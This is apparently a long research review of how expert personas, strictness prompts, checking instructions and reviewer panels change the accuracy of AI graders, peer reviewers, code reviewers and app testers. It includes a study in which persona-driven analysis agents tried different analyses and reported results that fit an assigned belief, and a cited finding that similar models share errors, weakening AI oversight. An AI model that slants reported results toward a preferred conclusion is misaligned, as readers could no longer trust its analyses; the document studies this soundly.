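With all three sentences of the strict persona, 14 of 17 open models no longer graded usably, and three of those gave almost every student zero. In a closer test of three models, the first sentence alone changed the average error by less than 2 points out of 35, while adding both rules raised the error to between 20 and 26 points. One of the three, Mistral-Small-24B, still failed when the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the rules. The full persona affected stronger models less, raising the average error by 0.9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.0 for GPT-5.5.

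On a second exam, the same strict persona made the grades given by seven of the 17 open models more accurate. Under the neutral prompt, most of the models had graded that exam too generously, and the extra severity partly cancelled this error. A developer who tested the strict persona only on the second exam might conclude that it made those seven models better graders.

Whether a stricter prompt helps depends on how strict the model already is. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers read the same 150 papers. A Claude Haiku model rated 7% of them weak accept or higher, while a Gemini Pro model did so for 99%. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions, so a critical persona might bring the Gemini model closer to the conference's standard and push the Claude model further from it. A prompt that suits one version of a model may also not suit the next. In *LLM Judges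 as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that the severity of AI essay graders shifted by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale when new versions were released.

Small changes to a prompt can move a model's threshold even without a persona. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing the order of the answer options moved language models' thresholds by an average of 0.78 standard deviations. The models' d′ changed by only 0.16 on average, in no consistent direction. A test of personas should therefore hold the rest of the prompt fixed, including the order of "accept" and "reject".

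### The same role on different models

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested six judge personas (strict, lenient, industry, logic, safety and helpfulness) on five small open models. The models judged whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct, with the reference answer in view.

The personas had little effect on the accuracy of the better judges. When verdicts were limited to ten tokens, accuracy varied across the personas by 0.08 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 for Phi-4. But the lenient persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, and when the models could reason at length, the strict persona cut Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the lenient judge accepted wrong answers and the strict one doubted right ones. This would mean that the two personas moved the threshold for accepting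 an answer in opposite directions, but the paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately.

The reference answer probably made the better judges more stable, because they only had to compare two answers. An AI reviewer looking for unknown flaws in a paper has no reference answer, so a persona could affect its verdict more.

Academic roles also affect some models more than others. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 review machine learning papers as a professor, a PhD student, an undergraduate or an industry expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 8 about 58% more often as a PhD student than with no role, and about 54% more often as a professor. GPT-4o's largest increase in 8s was about 51%, as an industry expert, and DeepSeek-V3's was about 21%.

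Chen and colleagues' results show that a title can change how generously an AI reviewer scores papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became about as generous with a junior academic title as with a senior one, so the shift doesn't look like an imitation of greater expertise. These results don't contradict the prediction that titles barely affect discrimination, because Chen and colleagues measured how often each role gave high scores but didn't check whether any role found more flaws.

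### Emergency doctors and more emergencies

*The Persona Paradox* shows that even a job title alone can shift a model's decision threshold. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues changed only the sentence in the prompt that assigned a role, such as emergency department physician or nurse. They tested four versions of the medical models HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedGemma-27B on 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases. The models had to recommend staying at home, routine care or emergency care.

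Medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1. This supports the suspicion that the same personas helped with emergency cases and hurt with primary care because they lowered the models' threshold for choosing emergency care. The job title may also be a clue about the patients, because people in an emergency department are more likely than most to need urgent treatment. In the exam-grading experiment, "harsh teaching assistant" included no such information about the students, which may be why it had little effect on its own.

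Adding "cautious" or "bold" to the physician's title had no consistent effect. The largest HuatuoGPT-o1 model classified 72% of cases as emergencies with the cautious persona and 69% with the bold one, while MedGemma-27B classified 85% as emergencies with the cautious persona and 87% with the bold one. Developers therefore can't assume that prompting a model to act as a cautious expert will make it more cautious.

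### Analysts with opposed beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents personas that held a belief about the question the agents were studying. The title refers to the many defensible choices researchers make when analysing data. In one experiment, agents analysed survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Some had a persona that believed it does, and others had one that believed the opposite. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular conclusion.

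Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposed personas tended to report effects in opposite directions. The gap between their average estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposed views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. They found the same pattern in questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria, and similar gaps with GPT-5.4.

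According to the agents' logs, opposed personas got nearly identical results in the first round. They then tried different analyses, and the gap widened with each round. For example, pro-immigration agents were more likely than anti-immigration agents to measure immigration by the number of new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. At the end, agents chose to report results that suited their persona better than their last-round average did.

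Two agents also reacted differently to almost the same finding. A simple analysis suggested that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and adjusted for them. Similarly, Mahoney's human reviewers were more likely to notice a mistake in a paper that contradicted their theory.

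The prediction that personas can bring bias therefore held, at least for agents that were assigned a belief and analysed data. The bias also changed which analyses the agents tried, which goes beyond the expected shift in scores and thresholds. A reviewer with a strong belief might likewise check different parts of a paper. But a title such as "world-class statistician" doesn't imply an opinion on immigration, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an ordinary expert persona has the same effect.

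Reviewers mostly found nothing seriously wrong with the final analyses. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160, with no significant difference between opposed personas. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts passed 31. The AI and human reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99 the agent had tried.

Miao and colleagues propose judging a reported result against the full range of defensible analyses. For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses by agents that had passed review, for about $100, and 71% gave a negative estimate. One human team had reported a strongly negative effect that looked overwhelming by the usual statistical test, but only about 3% of the agents' analyses were as extreme. A reviewer needs those other analyses to see how unusual the result is, whatever persona the prompt assigns.

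## Planted errors given to AI reviewers

To measure how many flaws AI reviewers miss, researchers have given them papers with planted errors, as the BMJ did with its reviewers.

In an early test, *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and asked GPT-4 to check the claims. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors in at least one of nine responses (three to each of three prompts). Eight other models of the time found none. The six papers whose errors GPT-4 missed didn't include a complete proof, so it would have needed outside knowledge to see the mistake.

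A pilot for that study came close to testing an expert persona separately from a checking instruction. The test paper included the false claim that every method of searching a sorted list of m numbers needs at least √m comparisons in the worst case. Binary search, which halves the list at every step, needs only about log₂ m, which for a million numbers is 20 comparisons instead of 1,000.

Both of the pilot's prompts began by calling GPT-4 an expert reviewer for a scientific conference. One then asked for a review. GPT-4's review mentioned binary search and its log m comparisons, but described the √m result as a significant advance if substantiated, and recommended conditional acceptance. The other prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step and check whether the claims were correct, and its response was that the claim seemed false. GPT-4 had the relevant fact both times, but the expert persona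 alone didn't lead it to the right conclusion. However, this is a single paper and a model from 2023, and Liu and Shah didn't try either prompt without the persona.

They also had GPT-4 verify 119 items from the checklists authors submit with NeurIPS papers. The authors had answered "yes" to every item, and 86.6% of those answers were right. GPT-4 had the same overall accuracy, but it disagreed with three quarters of the authors' wrong answers. If those disagreements were all correct, it caught 12 of 16 wrong answers and wrongly challenged 12 of 103 right ones, for a d′ of about 1.9.

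Planted errors are harder to find in full-length papers. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues used models to insert errors into papers accepted at ICML 2025, each undermining a key claim, and produced 713 paper-error pairs. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. The best, GPT 5, included the planted error among its top three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. With ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it in 21.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%. GPT 5's detection rate roughly doubled just because the list was longer, and when a paper has one planted error, a list of ten passages will consist mostly of false alarms or flaws that the paper already had.

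### A plain review and an instruction to cross-check

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Emad Alharbi tested how much a short checking instruction helps. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026. Each error contradicted evidence elsewhere in the manuscript, so a careful reader could in principle find it. Two open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reviewed each manuscript three times under every condition.

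With a plain review prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. They caught 22.2% with a second prompt that included instructions to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that references to figures and tables matched their content.

The two models were good at different things. With the plain prompt and text only, their detection rates for some types of error were:

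| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as "significantly outperforms (p = 0.08)" | 67% | 28% |
| Number in the abstract or introduction that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend, such as accuracy falling with depth when the tables show it rising | 0% | 0% |

A reader can spot the invalid statistical claim from a single sentence, because p-values above 0.05 conventionally don't count as significant. The other two errors require comparing distant parts of the paper. Pixtral-Large may also have had an advantage because it had proposed the planted errors. It then judged whether the reviews had caught them, although its verdicts matched human judgment in 92% of the 63 cases checked.

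With the plain prompt, adding the figures cut Qwen's detection rate from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%, while Qwen's scores for the papers rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10. With the checking instruction, Pixtral's detection rate was 25% with or without figures. Neither model reliably caught an error by looking at the figure that contradicted it. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models hadn't received, despite instructions to write "not assessable" in that case.

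The authors' apparent prestige did not significantly change error detection or scores. Alharbi hid the authors' identities or listed their affiliations as highly ranked or obscure-sounding institutions. Qwen's average score, for example, was 7.43 with no names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. Human reviewers of a finance paper, by contrast, were far more likely to recommend rejection when they saw a little-known author's name instead of a Nobel laureate's. But the obscure institutions were fictitious, and a famous person's name may influence a model more than a famous university does. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured papers by well-known authors.

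The study didn't vary a reviewer persona, so it can't show whether "You are a world-class statistician" would have done as well as the checking instruction. It also gives no false alarm rates, so the rise in detection from 12.1% to 22.2% may only reflect a lower threshold for reporting an error. A drop of 0.4 standard deviations would be enough to produce it. Both models are also weak by current standards.

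### Conclusions that the results don't support

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted a kind of error that human reviewers also often miss. They started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had a model edit them so that the results no longer supported the conclusions. Some edits turned a correlation into a causal claim, some added a conclusion that no experiment supported, and some weakened a result that a conclusion depended on. For comparison, they made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British.

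They then compared the reviews of the edited and original papers. A reviewer who noticed the faulty reasoning should, on average, say more about soundness, write fewer positive comments and give a lower score. For all twelve AI reviewers, including ones based on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the faulty reasoning did not change any of these measures significantly more than the harmless edits did.

The models may still have noticed some errors. The test measures average changes in whole reviews, so it could miss a reviewer that mentions one error in every six or seven. It did detect a change when Dycke and Gurevych added a comment about the planted error to every review and lowered the scores.

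They also compared a generic prompt with one that included the conference's reviewing guidelines. The generic prompt ranked higher for three of the four models tested with both, though all the effects were tiny. Conference guidelines mostly describe what a good review should cover and don't include instructions to find the result that supports each conclusion.

A later system works more like that. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to keep a log as it reads. The model records a claim from the introduction as "to be verified", looks for the relevant experiment, and marks the claim as supported, weak or invalid. Every criticism in the final review must cite log entries.

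On 115 of the papers with planted reasoning errors, ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The best prompting-only system, which used a larger model with 397 billion parameters, mentioned 21%. Chance could plausibly explain a six-point gap on 115 papers. The gap was widest for overstated findings, such as correlations presented as causes. ProReviewer mentioned 24% of these, and the larger model mentioned 9%.

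The training makes this a poor test of prompts, but another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the procedure. When Fang and colleagues trained the same small model in the same stages and with the same rewards, but without the log and step-by-step investigation, it caught 17%. ProReviewer also recorded some errors in its log but left them out of the review, so some of the errors counted as missed had been found but not reported. The same may have happened with the BMJ's reviewers.

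### Specific questions about code

The clearest evidence that specific questions can do more than lower the threshold comes from software security. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built for the technology company Huawei with 38 "prompt experts". These are sequences of questions that senior developers wrote about particular security flaws, not personas.

In the sequence of questions for memory leaks, where a program reserves memory and never releases it, the model first describes what the functions in the code do. It then lists every path from the point where the program reserves the memory to the end of the function, and finally says whether any path fails to release the memory. For some flaws, the model instead judges whether a set of statements is true or false. One statement might be that a calculation's result determines how much memory to reserve,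 and another that the code checks the numbers that go into the calculation. If the first is true and the second false, the review system reports a possible overflow. A separate program reads the code first and selects only the relevant sequences, so the model doesn't look for memory leaks in code that never reserves memory.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 345 programs with real flaws that developers had found and 337 without. They measured recall, which is the same as the detection rate, and precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. F1 combines the two:

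F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

(They calculated all three as weighted averages over the types of flaw, so their F1 doesn't follow exactly from the overall precision and recall.)

The full system, which used Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 of 63.98%. F1 fell to 47.17% when a single question about whether the flaw was present replaced each sequence of detailed questions. Recall fell from 62.7% to 43.3%, while precision stayed at about 75%. A reviewer who finds more flaws only by lowering the threshold for reporting them would normally lose precision, so the detailed questions seem to have helped the system distinguish real flaws from false alarms.

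In a separate comparison, a prompt that listed the relevant categories of flaw and asked whether any were present did worse than one that simply asked for all the flaws, with an F1 of 39.0% instead of 45.6% for Qwen2.5. Human reviewers also gained little from a reporting checklist they were free to ignore. The company's developers wrote the questions and supplied the test programs, so the system might do less well elsewhere.

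*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) reports a similar pattern for bugs in real software. With a basic prompt, most models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini tended to call code buggy whether it was or not. Models did substantially better when the prompt included the specific rule the code might violate or an example fix for the same kind of bug.

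### Current models and long checking instructions

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, came closest to testing the central claim on strong models. They planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included flipped signs in equations, percentages that add up to more than 100, and citations that reverse what the cited paper found.

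The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro either of two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report "as if you were a journal referee". The other was 978 lines long and contained detailed instructions for checking the mathematics, numbers, citations and general content.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAIReview, which reviews a paper one passage at a time, with a single request to list every issue in the paper. For each passage, OpenAIReview has the model go through a fixed list of checks and compare the text with a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The table shows the study's results beside those for Zubeldia's astrophysics papers and Alharbi's text-only reviews.

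| Study and model | Detection rate, short or plain prompt | Detection rate, specific checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi: Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11% | 22% |
| Alharbi: Pixtral-Large | 18% | 25% |
| Zubeldia: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Zubeldia: Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Zubeldia: GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Nguyen: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Nguyen: Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
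| Nguyen: GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |

Checks helped in every row, but in Zubeldia's study they barely helped GPT-5.5, which may already do most of them without being told. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained most where the instructions were most concrete. Its detection rate rose from 13% to 58% for numerical errors and from 2% to 45% for mathematical ones, but only from 27% to 36% for general issues. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini.

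The long prompt had an advantage because its four areas matched the four types of planted error, and the same team wrote both the prompt and the errors. On copies of the papers without planted errors, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, although the rate varied with the prompt.

We can't credit the whole gain in Nguyen's study to the list of checks, because OpenAIReview also splits the paper up and keeps a summary. Some of the gain may also come from a lower threshold for commenting. On a separate set of papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 13 comments per paper with OpenAIReview and 3.7 with the single request. Structure doesn't always help, either. A system called 'coarse gives each section to a separate agent and then filters the comments, but all four models tested with it found fewer planted errors than with the single request.

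Zubeldia's team also tested their own system, Skepthical, which retrieves the cited papers and compares them with the manuscript's claims about them. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to have already learned the literature. This fits the prediction that supplying a fact helps when the model lacks it, but Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which may explain some of its advantage in astrophysics.

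### No direct test of the persona

No published planted-error test appears to vary the expert persona and the checking instruction separately. Zubeldia and colleagues gave their short prompt a role but no checks, so it resembles a bare persona prompt. Their long checking prompt clearly outperformed it for two of three models, but they didn't test a prompt with no role or add "world-class astrophysicist" to either prompt. Liu and Shah varied the instruction while keeping the persona, but only on one short paper.

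The evidence is therefore fairly direct for checking instructions but indirect for personas. An expert title could still add a few points to a model's detection rate, although the tests on exam questions and conference papers give little reason to expect it.

### Whether the criticisms are right

Planted errors show which errors a reviewer misses, but not whether its other criticisms are any good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each criticism came from one of the journal's human reviewers or from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists decided whether it was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

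On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The other two models did about as well as the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human did, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

The format favoured the models. Kim and colleagues told the models to raise at most five points and to support each with quotations. The human reviewers had no such instructions and raised almost nine points on average. A reviewer's five best points would be little help to someone who needs a complete list of flaws. Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing how a subfield normally works, losing track of material spread over several long files, or treating minor issues as serious. An expert title might help with subfield conventions if the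 model knows them and isn't using them, but it could also make the model more prone to treating minor issues as serious.

False alarms matter even more when another model acts on the review. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, with one chance to revise each answer that a reviewer rejected. Each reviewer judged the same solutions.

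| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52 |

The model reviewing its own work caught the most errors, but reviews by gpt-oss-20b produced the only significant improvement. The d′ for gpt-oss-20b was about 2.2, compared with about 1.5 for self-review. Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, and the solver changed three of them, making all three wrong. Self-review would have done more harm if the solver had acted on more of this criticism.

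The reviewers differed in model family as well as ability, so ability alone may not explain the results. With only 100 problems, the difference in final accuracy between gpt-oss-20b and self-review could also be due to chance. Still, a developer who chose a reviewer by its detection rate would have picked the wrong one here, and could make the same mistake with a harsh persona.

### Comparison with the human trials

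BMJ reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in the papers they reviewed. The two models in Alharbi's study did worse, even with the checking instruction. GPT-5.5 found about twice the BMJ reviewers' share in astrophysics after a one-sentence request to write as a journal referee. That request evidently didn't limit GPT-5.5 to what a typical referee finds, contrary to the prediction that a model imitating an expert reviewer would miss about two thirds of major errors.

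These results don't establish that GPT-5.5 is twice as good as a BMJ reviewer, because none of the studies gave the same planted errors to people. Finding a flipped sign or a mismatched percentage is also a different test from recognizing a badly designed trial, and human reviewers can get bored with checking arithmetic, which models don't.

The prediction about types of error was more accurate. The models often caught an invalid p-value, a familiar flaw, but never caught a reversed trend. The prompted 397-billion-parameter model noticed only 9% of overstated findings. Reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine were similarly poor at noticing that results didn't support a conclusion.

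Specific checks also helped models, as predicted, but the gains were much smaller than the gap between the beginners who used the COBPeer checklist and the journals' usual reviewers. The type of error may explain some of the difference, because COBPeer's users looked mainly for missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no AI reviewer mentioned that it was missing. A yes-or-no question about that statement would direct a reviewer to the gap, but Litvak didn't test one.

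## Panels of personas compared with repeated runs and different models

All the AI reviewers in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, so a larger panel of similar reviewers would probably have missed them too. A panel of personas helps only if its members miss different errors.

A fair test would compare a panel of personas with the same number of runs without personas, and ideally with the same number of different models. It would also count the false alarms from each. The ReviewerToo paper did not report results for a panel of repeated default reviews, but other studies have made parts of this comparison.

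### Strict and lenient reviewers of the same answer

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small peer review system for answering exam questions. One copy of a model answers a question and shows its reasoning. Other copies review the answer independently, and a meta-reviewer then accepts it or sends it back with suggestions. The researchers ran the system with and without reviewer personas on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two Mixtral models and Llama 3.3.

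Personas lowered the accuracy of the final answers in 11 of 15 comparisons and raised it in three. On average, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on GPQA and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rose by 1.0 on MMLU. Each figure comes from three runs of 100 questions, so chance could explain a gap of two or three points in a single comparison. But all five models did worse with personas on both GPQA and GSM8K.

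The personas differed in strictness, not expertise. The prompt required the conservative reviewer to make two independent checks before calling an answer wrong. The aggressive reviewer had to reject an answer if any essential step was missing or unjustified, and list at least two weaknesses even when the answer was correct. Wang and colleagues found that aggressive reviewers often criticized correct answers needlessly, which could confuse the meta-reviewer and lead to unnecessary changes. They also concluded that personas added little to the random variation already present in reviews.

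This is good evidence against mixing harsh and lenient reviewers, but it is less informative about a panel of, say, a statistician and a physicist.

### Thirty-two personas and thirty-two identical agents

Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, tested a much larger panel. Its members acted as users talking to a chatbot and noted any problems, rather than reviewing a document. In the main experiment, 32 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 each held a conversation with GPT-5.4 on 15 tasks, such as fixing an account error. Each agent had a detailed persona with a job, a level of expertise and a personality profile, plus a running record of its trust, frustration and patience.

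After merging reports of the same problem, Jung and Na found that the number of distinct issues grew with the number of agents, N, roughly as follows:

distinct issues = 7.8 × N^0.69

An exponent of 1 would mean that each new agent adds as many new issues as the first one found, and an exponent of 0 would mean that extra agents add nothing. With personas, the exponent was 0.69, so doubling the panel multiplies the number of issues found by 2^0.69, or about 1.61. With 32 identical agents instead of personas, the exponent was 0.67, which gives a factor of about 1.59. Going from one agent to 32 multiplies the issues found by about 10.9 with personas and 10.2 without. This difference is negligible because the persona panel's exponent ranges from 0.62 to 0.76, depending on how similar two reports must be to count as the same issue.

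Most of the benefit of adding agents therefore seems to come from random differences between conversations. But the exponent describes only how fast the total grows. Two panels could have the same exponent even if one found twice as many issues at every size. A smaller experiment, with eight agents per condition on three tasks, compared the amounts:

| Agents | Issues noted per session | Standard deviation of scores |
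|---|---|---|
| Structured personas | 13.2 | 0.087 |
| Simple personas | 9.0 | 0.160 |
| No persona | 8.6 | 0.164 |
| One agent repeated eight times | 12.8 | 0.151 |

Agents with structured personas noted 47% more issues per session than agents with simple ones, and their scores were much more consistent. Agents with simple personas, which are closest to an ordinary expert-persona prompt, did barely better than agents with no persona. The repeated agent apparently had a structured persona too, and it noted almost as many issues as the varied panel. This suggests that the elaborate prompt mattered more than having different personas. However, the table counts an issue again each time another agent notes it, so the varied panel may still have found more distinct issues.

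Nobody checked whether the issues were real, so we can't tell from these counts whether structured personas found more real problems or just raised more complaints.

### When a tester chooses where to go

Personas did better in a study of app testing. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-4o and o4-mini carry out one task in each of 15 mobile apps. The nine personas came from an analysis of 1,500 human testing sessions. Each persona specified whether to explore methodically or jump around, which parts of the screen to favour, and what kind of text to type.

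An agent with one of these personas triggered between 29 and 38 crash bugs, compared with 22 for an agent without a persona. A crash is hard to mistake for anything else, so the difference can't be explained by persona agents being quicker to complain. The personas had a less consistent advantage on functional bugs, where the app keeps running but does the wrong thing. The agent without a persona triggered three, and the persona agents triggered between two and six each. Three of the researchers had to agree that each functional bug was real.

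At least for crashes, Yu and colleagues also made a fair comparison between the nine personas pooled together and nine runs of the agent without a persona. The personas triggered substantially more distinct crash bugs, and the researchers concluded that diverse behaviour matters more than repetition.

The personas may have done better because each took better routes through the app, not because their routes differed more. Every persona beat the plain agent on its own, and most persona agents wasted fewer actions. The researchers also scored how similar the agents' routes were, with 1 meaning identical. Repeated runs without a persona had similarities of 0.31 to 0.70, about as varied as one pair of different personas, which had similarities of 0.27 to 0.67.

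*Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (Hachalli Karanam and Kennady, 2025) reports less direct evidence. The study gave nine personas to committees based on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 2 Vision. Only about 12% of the bugs were found by more than one persona, but the personas had different goals. The attacker tried to break into the site's database, while the accessibility tester checked keyboard navigation and colour contrast. These goals work like checking instructions, so the low overlap can't be credited to the roles alone. The study also had no repeated runs without personas, which might have overlapped just as little.

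In a separate test with 20 planted bugs, a single agent found 15 and raised three false alarms, while a committee of three found 18 and raised one. Finding more bugs with fewer false alarms would mean the committee was better at telling bugs from correct behavior, though three extra bugs is a small difference. The committee's members also discussed each action and voted on it, so the gain could have come from the discussion, the voting or the extra models.

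Personas may help more when a tester has to choose what to explore. An app tester sees only the screens its own actions open, so a persona that keeps typing invalid values can reach errors that a plain agent never triggers. Reviewers of a report all get the same text, so a persona can change which passages they concentrate on and how readily they complain, but it can't show them anything the other reviewers don't have.

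The chatbot experiment offers some support for this idea. When the task was to fix intermittent timeouts, an agent with an expert persona began by giving details of the servers and the pattern of failures. An agent with a novice persona described the same problem vaguely and was satisfied with generic advice. Jung and Na then had another model, GLM-5, score all the conversations without access to the personas. It rated the chatbot slightly lower in conversations led by expert personas (0.909 out of 1, against 0.934 for novices). The expert personas' questions therefore seem to have drawn out weaker answers, which stricter scoring alone wouldn't do.

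No one has tried the same personas in both settings, so the explanation is still a guess. The app-testing personas also included instructions for the agent, much as the roles in perspective-based reading came with procedures, so an expert title alone might not have the same effect. An AI reviewer that must decide which files to open in a large codebase falls between the two settings.

### The price of pooling

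Pooling reviewers' findings also pools their false alarms. Rajan (2026), in *MultiVer*, shows how serious this problem can be. The system uses four agents, partly based on Claude Opus 4.5, to look for security flaws, correctness bugs, slow code and poor style. The agents are specialists with different things to check, not personas. In the main version, the system flags code if either the security or the correctness agent raises a warning.

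Rajan tested the system on 100 pieces of Python code with real security flaws and 102 pieces in which developers had fixed the flaw. The security agent alone detected 65.7% of the flawed pieces. The full panel detected 82.7%, but it also flagged 85.0% of the fixed ones. That gives a d′ of about −0.1, so its warnings gave essentially no information about whether the code was still flawed. Flagging all 202 pieces would have detected every flaw, and a slightly larger share of the warnings would have been correct (49.5% instead of 48.8%).

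A weighted vote among the four agents reduced the false alarm rate to 35.3%, but the detection rate also fell, to 37.7%, giving a d′ of about 0.1. Changing the voting rule moved the threshold for flagging code but didn't make the panel any better at telling flawed code from fixed code.

Rajan argues that the trade is worthwhile for security audits, because a missed flaw can lead to a breach while a false alarm takes only an engineer's time. That is a good reason to set a low threshold, but the warnings still need to save the engineer some work. For comparison, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on labelled examples had detected 81.3% of flaws, and 63.9% of its warnings were correct. On a test set that is half flawed code, this implies a false alarm rate of about 46% and a d′ of about 1.0.

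The test was unusually difficult for the panel because a flawed piece of code and its fixed version may differ by a single safety check. The system might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code unrelated to passwords, databases or web addresses.

### Counting what two reviewers both miss

To find out whether a second reviewer adds anything, researchers need to count the errors that both reviewers miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides the necessary figures. The study used 30 pieces of work produced by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks, with five planted errors in each. One review came from Claude in a fresh session and the other from GPT-5.4, with the same instructions for what to check. Their results for the 150 errors were:

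| | GPT-5.4 caught it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 caught it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 missed it | 29 | 65 |

A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors both reviewers caught divided by the number at least one caught. Here it is 35 ÷ 85, or 41%. A low value means the reviewers catch different errors, but the index leaves out the 65 errors that both missed, shown in the bottom right corner.

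The 65 errors that both models missed make up 43% of the 150 errors. Claude missed 94 in all and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about 54 (94 × 86 ÷ 150), so they shared about 11 more than chance would produce.

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa applied to these results, with two reviewers agreeing about an error when both catch it or both miss it. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 100 of the 150 errors, or 66.7%. Given how many errors each caught, they would agree on 51.9% by chance. Error consistency is therefore about 0.31, where 0 means independent and 1 means that both catch and miss exactly the same errors. A positive value doesn't prove that two models work alike, since errors that are hard for everyone also produce shared misses.

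Two models can also get an exam question wrong in different ways. If they choose different wrong answers, error consistency still counts that as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed CAPA, which uses the same formula but counts two models as agreeing only to the extent that they both give the same option a high probability.

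### What a second model adds

Song found that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude caught 64 (42.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference is 6.7 to 22.0 points. This looks like a strong case for mixing models.

But GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces that allowed both comparisons, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair caught 56.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Running GPT-5.4 twice, without Claude, would therefore have given most of the gain that came from adding GPT-5.4. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 points.

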